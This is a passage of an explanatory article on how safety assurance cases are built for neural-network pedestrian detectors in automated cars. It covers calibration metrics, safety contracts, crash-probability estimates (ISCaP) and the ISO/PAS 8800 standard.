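In a dissertation defended in December 2025, Feifel looks for evidence inside the network. The dissertation cites KI Absicherung as an initiative working on the same use case and shares its aim of a SOTIF-based argument supported by metrics. Feifel changes the detector so that it also marks body parts. During training, the network learns a typical internal representation for each part. For example, the training objective pulls the features of an arm towards the representation for arms and pushes other features away. An engineer can then see that the network reported a person because it found features close to those of a head and an arm.

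Feifel proposes to measure how well this ordering has worked. The starting point is the silhouette coefficient,

SC = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance from an example to others of its own kind and b is its distance to the nearest other group. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated groups. Feifel adapts the measure because background features can be scattered between the groups.

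According to Feifel, the ordered representation also helps a detector adapt to real streets when its only labelled training images are synthetic, which matters for a project that relied on simulated scenes. The cluster measure is still indirect evidence. It can show that the network separates arms from background in the test images, but a safety argument also needs evidence that better separation leads to fewer missed pedestrians. Feifel's outline of a safety argument leaves robustness and uncertainty open.

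### Evidence from safeguards on the road

Some safeguards work only if the network's output shows when an answer is unreliable. Testers check the network's confidence scores with the **expected calibration error**. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

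The calibration error depends on the number of bins. Suppose a network gives 100 answers with 60 per cent confidence, of which 70 are correct, and another 100 with 90 per cent confidence, of which 80 are correct. If each group has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in both, so the calibration error is 10 points. If one bin holds all 200 answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 75 per cent and the error is zero. Very narrow bins inflate the error, because chance alone produces gaps when a bin holds only a few answers. Testers should therefore state the number of bins and keep it the same in every comparison.

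Valeo reduced this error from 1.9 to 1.1 with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged, so it cannot recover a missed pedestrian, but it can give later components a better measure of how reliable each prediction is. Valeo calculated the error over all pixels. Road, buildings and sky usually fill most of a street image, so the error could fall even if the probabilities for pedestrians became less reliable.

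**Monte Carlo dropout** estimates uncertainty by running the same image through the network many times, each time with some of its internal units switched off at random. If the outputs vary widely, the estimated uncertainty is high. Nagel reports that the results usually differed little from the ordinary calibrated scores, so Valeo used the calibrated scores, which need only one run. This agreement does not show that either method is reliable, since both could give high confidence to the same mistake.

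Valeo used the scores in a safeguard for video. Where confidence in the current image is low, the software takes features from earlier images and shifts them to allow for movement. Nagel describes the gain in robustness against sudden disturbances as drastic. The safeguard is limited because earlier images don't show a pedestrian who has only just stepped into view.

A monitor can also look for inputs outside the conditions the network was built for. Map data can show that the car has left the permitted area, and a rain sensor can detect weather outside the ODD. Statistical methods compare the camera image with the training data. To use such a monitor as evidence, testers have to show how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar images and that the data used to build and test it were sufficient. The second is harder to show because they can test the monitor only on the kinds of unfamiliar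 images they have collected.

### Evidence workstreams

Hüger puts the number of mechanisms that the project developed and evaluated at about 80. Gimm and Schicktanz describe how the partners divided the work: some methods change the network, some examine its inside, some treat it as a closed box, and others combine several approaches. To turn this collection into evidence, the project set up **evidence workstreams**, small teams with four roles:

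- the **method developer** builds the measure and specifies the data it needs;
- the **data engineer** manages the data and checks how well they cover the relevant situations;
- the **test engineer** designs tests of whether the measure works;
- the **safety engineer** checks that the measure and the test results are valid, and turns them into evidence for the assurance case.

The team starts from a catalogue of measures and ranks those that might reduce a given insufficiency. It designs the tests before implementing the chosen measures, and the data engineer checks whether the data allow a statistically significant result. If a measure works well enough, the team adds it to the system and adds its test results to the assurance case. Otherwise, the team combines it with other measures and tests again, or returns to the catalogue. The team may also recommend changing the requirements or adding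 a component elsewhere in the car.

Designing the tests first makes it harder to choose a flattering metric afterwards. But the method developer also runs the tests, so their reliability depends heavily on how closely the safety engineer checks them. Trying many measures also raises the risk that some will pass by luck. If 80 useless measures each had a 5 per cent chance of passing a test, about four would pass.

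Repeated trials with different data would expose many results that were due to luck. The partners discussed using cross-validation, which repeats training and testing with different divisions of the data, to make their benchmark results more significant. According to Nagel, they agreed not to use it because it would have taken too much computing time.

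## The assurance case: how the argument is built and how far it holds

An assurance case for a pedestrian detector has to connect a danger on the road with results from a test bench. KI Absicherung built the connection in steps:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car keeps driving towards a person crossing at a junction |
| Safety goal | The car brakes in time for pedestrians in its path |
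| Safety contract | Under listed assumptions, the detector finds pedestrians with a stated accuracy |
| Goals specific to DNNs | The network works in all relevant conditions, for sound reasons, and stays stable |
| Evidence | Test reports, records of development, results for safeguards |

Each row is meant to support the one above it. Even if the evidence is sound, the argument fails if any step between rows does not hold.

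### A contract for the detector

"Detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague to test. Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, replace it with a safety contract, which states what the detector guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold. Their example covers urban streets:

- **Assumptions:** the pedestrians who matter for safety measure between 50 and 250 centimetres and are 3 to 50 metres away.
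- **Guarantees:** in each frame, the detector finds every pedestrian who is less than half hidden, places the box within 20 centimetres of the true position, and reports a confidence of at least 70 per cent.

The 50-metre range just covers the 48 metres that Feifel reports for an emergency stop from 50 km/h. But like Feifel's miss rates, the contract leaves out a child who is still more than half hidden behind a parked car. It may also leave out a person lying on the road, who may be less than 50 centimetres high, because it does not specify which dimension counts. Burton and colleagues say the example may be incomplete. A full safety case would need to show that other parts of the car cover whatever the contract excludes.

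Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes such a contract as a formula. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A stands for the assumptions, M(i) for the system's output and G for the guarantees. Nobody can prove this for every possible street scene, so an acceptance criterion (AC) replaces certainty with a probability:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

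Testers estimate the probability from the share of test inputs that meet the guarantees. This gives every test input equal weight, although some situations are far more common on the road than others. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at night. If 5 per cent of the test cases are at night, the measured miss rate is 1.45 per cent. If 20 per cent of real encounters are at night, the true rate is 2.8 per cent. With a limit of 2 per cent, the detector would pass the test but exceed the limit on the road. Burton accepts that nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs in traffic, so a measured failure rate is only a proxy for the real one.

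### Three goals for the network

Below the contract, the argument turns to the weaknesses peculiar to DNNs. Schwalbe and colleagues derive one safety goal from each of the three ways in which they think a network can fail to generalise:

- **Safe performance across the relevant conditions.** The network must do well enough overall and also on each subset that is critical for safety, such as children or people in rain.
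- **Correct internal concepts and reasoning.** The network must represent the features that matter, such as parts of the body, and draw the right conclusions from them.
- **Stability.** Slight changes that can realistically occur, such as sensor noise or dust on the lens, must not upset the output.

The first goal rests mainly on tests, which cover only a sample of scenes. Engineers assume that the network behaves similarly in the scenes between the samples. If it detects a pedestrian, for instance, it should still detect them when a distant traffic light changes colour. The goals for reasoning and stability are meant to justify that assumption.

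The first goal is demanding because conditions can combine in so many ways. Ten attributes, such as age, clothing and weather, with four possible values each, give more than a million combinations. Testers could instead cover every pair of values, of which there are only 720, but they might then miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide.

Evidence for correct reasoning is the hardest to get. Engineers can write a rule and formally verify that the network obeys it, or they can extract the network's own rules and inspect them. Formal verification needs requirements expressed as limits on the values of particular units in the network, and engineers seldom know what those units mean. In 2020 the available solvers were also too slow for large networks and could handle only some designs. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization*, Schwalbe and Schels suggest tying some of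 the network's intermediate outputs to concepts that people understand, such as "foot", so that engineers could state and check rules about how the concepts relate. Schwalbe and Schels demonstrated the underlying analysis only on a minimal example. Feifel's work on body parts, described above, applies a similar idea to a pedestrian detector.

Developers can use the tree of goals to see what kind of evidence is missing, but not to work out how much a given piece of evidence reduces the risk. Schwalbe and colleagues left that question to later research.

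### The same score, different risks

The sample acceptance criterion that Burton and colleagues attach to their contract is a **remaining accuracy rate** of 95 per cent, with the remaining errors spread equally across all scenarios. The measure comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020), which calls an answer certain if its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all cases in which the network's answer is certain and correct, and the **remaining error rate** is the share in which it is certain and wrong.

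Confident errors are the most dangerous, because an uncertain answer can prompt the car to slow down or rely more on its radar. In an invented example, two detectors each examine 1,000 pedestrians and get 950 confidently right, so both meet the 95 per cent criterion. The rest of the system misses 1 per cent of the cases the detector flags as uncertain, but 20 per cent of its confident errors.

| Per 1,000 pedestrians | Cautious detector | Overconfident detector |
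|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 950 | 950 |
| Flagged as uncertain | 40 | 10 |
| Confident errors | 10 | 40 |
| Flagged cases the system misses | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Confident errors the system misses | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| **Pedestrians left undetected** | **2.4** | **8.1** |

The overconfident detector leaves more than three times as many people undetected. A separate limit on the remaining error rate would reveal this difference. The totals still depend on how well the other safeguards work in cases where the camera-based detection fails. If darkness impairs several safeguards at once, so that they miss half of the confident errors instead of a fifth, the totals rise to 5.4 and 20.1.

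The measure is also harder to apply to pedestrian detection than to image classification, where Henne and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. A classifier gives every image a label and a confidence score, but a detector that overlooks a pedestrian may produce no box, and so no score to compare with the threshold. Developers would need another sign of doubt, such as a weak detection that the software would normally discard.

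The requirement to spread errors equally guards against a detector whose 50 failures all involve children. Its protection depends on how finely the developers divide the scenarios. If they compare only day and night, for example, errors can be equally common in both and still fall mostly on wheelchair users.

### Where the thresholds come from

It is unclear why the figure should be 95 per cent rather than 99. Willers and colleagues concede that in many cases nobody can calculate the value at which a network becomes safe enough, and that there is no settled way to tell when a safety concern has been dealt with sufficiently.

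Thresholds for failure rates can sometimes be calculated. Suppose the whole system may overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, and the other safeguards perform as in the table. Forty flagged cases account for 0.4 of that one pedestrian. The remaining 0.6 allows three confident errors per 1,000 pedestrians, since the system fails to catch a fifth of them. This calculation gives the threshold a basis, but the result is only as reliable as the assumed 20 per cent.

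Many other metrics have no such link to harm. Nobody can say how large a drop in accuracy on noisy images is acceptable without knowing how often such noise occurs and how the rest of the car responds to it. Even that information would not be enough to set an acceptable limit for a measure of how cleanly a network separates arms from background.

Willers and colleagues look to standardisation so that companies can pool their experience and agree on thresholds. That would stop each developer from choosing a convenient threshold, but an agreed one can still be wrong. Burton suggests treating assurance as a cycle, with developers improving the network and gathering evidence until the argument is convincing. Burton expects that in many applications it will not be convincing unless developers also require less of the network, for example by restricting where the car may drive. This is a reasonable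 answer for a company prepared to give up a feature, but somebody must still decide what counts as convincing.

Society can set a limit on risk more easily for the whole car than for a neural network. Burton and colleagues cite the automated-driving guidelines in ISO/TR 4804, under which a system should be demonstrably safer than the average human driver and free of unreasonable risk. Developers then have to translate that limit into a requirement for one component.

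### From missed frames to crashes

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, argue that safety cases for individual components usually omit this translation. Their criticism is general and does not name KI Absicherung. One published template gives a sample limit of 89 crashes per million miles for the car and a sample claim that a component correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them, but it does not connect the two numbers.

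Their remedy, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), starts from situations in which a perception error can cause a crash. For each one, engineers work out which sequence of errors would be dangerous and multiply three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(dangerous errors, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

Salay and colleagues analyze a case in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A detector based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, processes the scene ten times per second. In the worst case, losing track of the vehicle for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, makes a collision unavoidable. The tracking software drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. A collision therefore requires the detector to miss the vehicle at least 14 times during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

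They measured the miss rate on KITTI, a set of recordings from Karlsruhe, and added a margin for sampling error. Assuming that misses are independent, they then calculated the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

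A detector that misses one frame in twenty can therefore be fairly reliable over a whole approach. Crowded scenes are rare, and the detector missed a smaller share of vehicles in them, yet they account for almost 90 per cent of the combined risk estimate because only 67 test frames leave a wide margin of uncertainty. Developers can use ISCaP to see where more testing would help most.

Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres and, to be cautious, that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. This gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a crash per frame. At 40 km/h, that is one crash in about 5,000 kilometres from a single type of hazard. The true rate may be far lower because the calculation is deliberately pessimistic, but the limit itself would not justify putting a car on the road.

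The calculation is too optimistic in another respect. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not independent when a vehicle looks unusual, because a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognised one vehicle in 1,000, the chance of a dangerous sequence would be more than ten times the calculated limit. The same applies to pedestrians, but the project's example contract sets no limit on consecutive misses, although Burton includes such a limit among the guarantees a contract can contain.

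ISCaP also needs an allowance for hazards nobody has analysed. Salay and colleagues leave its value open in their example, but suggest deriving it from American statistics. In those statistics, a standard list of scenarios covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. Those crashes involved human drivers, and a neural network may fail in situations that people handle easily. The completeness objection to lists of safety concerns therefore also applies to lists of driving hazards.

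ISCaP supplies a reason for each number required of the detector. It also reduces the work of updating the safety case after retraining. The developers repeat the tests at the bottom of the argument and recalculate the rest, while the analysis of driving situations stays the same.

### An attempt at proof

Arguments in GSN are written in ordinary language, so a gap can go unnoticed. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, translated a small safety argument into formal logic and checked it with theorem-proving software. Their work was separate from the project, although Burton contributed to both.

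The usual overlap score, IoU, is a poor measure of safety when a box does not fully cover a pedestrian. For example, a box that cuts off someone's arm can score above 0.5, while a much larger box around the whole person can score below it. If the car avoids the box but leaves no extra margin, the higher-scoring box is more dangerous because the arm lies outside it.

The proposed measure enlarges every box. Engineers go through the training images, find the greatest enlargement that any box needs to cover its label, and apply it to all boxes on the road. In the example, each box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. The argument for the measure had two premises:

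1. The training data faithfully represent the operational design domain.
2. On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.

The conclusion was that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians on the road, but this did not follow from the original premises. Cheng and colleagues could prove it only after adding the trivial rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C, and a premise that the labels cover the pedestrians. That premise can be false, because people draw the labels and sometimes draw them badly.

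The missing premise also affects attempts to calculate confidence in a safety case. Some researchers use Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining degrees of belief from different evidence. Given full confidence in both original premises, the method would give full confidence in the conclusion, even though the labels might be wrong. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the calculated figure is at best an upper limit unless somebody has shown that the premises logically imply the conclusion.

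A valid proof establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. For their proof to work, Cheng and colleagues interpret "faithfully represent" to mean that whatever holds for all the training data also holds everywhere in the operational design domain. They call this assumption extremely strong, and no real data set could satisfy it. Enlarging the boxes to 2.28 times their original area also means the car may brake for people standing safely on the pavement, and it does not help a pedestrian the detector has missed entirely. The benefit of formalising the argument is that reviewers can see exactly which assumptions to question. KI Absicherung's full argument would be much harder to formalise because it uses many kinds of evidence and defines few terms precisely.

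### What came after the project

The partners had brought their method to the drafting of ISO/PAS 8800, which was published in December 2024. The standard extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data sets, verify and validate it, plan measures for its operation, and combine the results in an assurance argument. Because the standard covers AI in vehicles generally, it does not set an acceptable miss rate for a pedestrian detector.

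The overall approach resembles the project's, but this is weak evidence of influence, because Burton and two co-authors had already recommended safety contracts for machine learning in 2017, two years before KI Absicherung began. The partners helped draft the text, so they could have shaped it, but their involvement doesn't show which requirements came from them.

Networks also keep changing after a safety argument is complete. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that further training alters a network's weights and so invalidates earlier proofs about its behaviour. Their survey, which appeared shortly before ISO/PAS 8800, found that the car industry's AI standards covered data and the whole life of a system less thoroughly than general AI standards did. The successor project, Safe AI Engineering, aims to support a safety argument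 throughout the life of an AI function. It works with three use cases and scheduled its midterm event for September 2026.

Companies that already have driverless cars on the road can also argue from their accident records. Waymo, for example, compares how often its cars and human drivers are involved in injury crashes. Such figures include the effects of failures shared between sensors, which are hard to estimate in component arguments. However, the figures become available only after the cars are in traffic, and they cannot show in advance whether a newly trained detector is as safe as the one it replaces.
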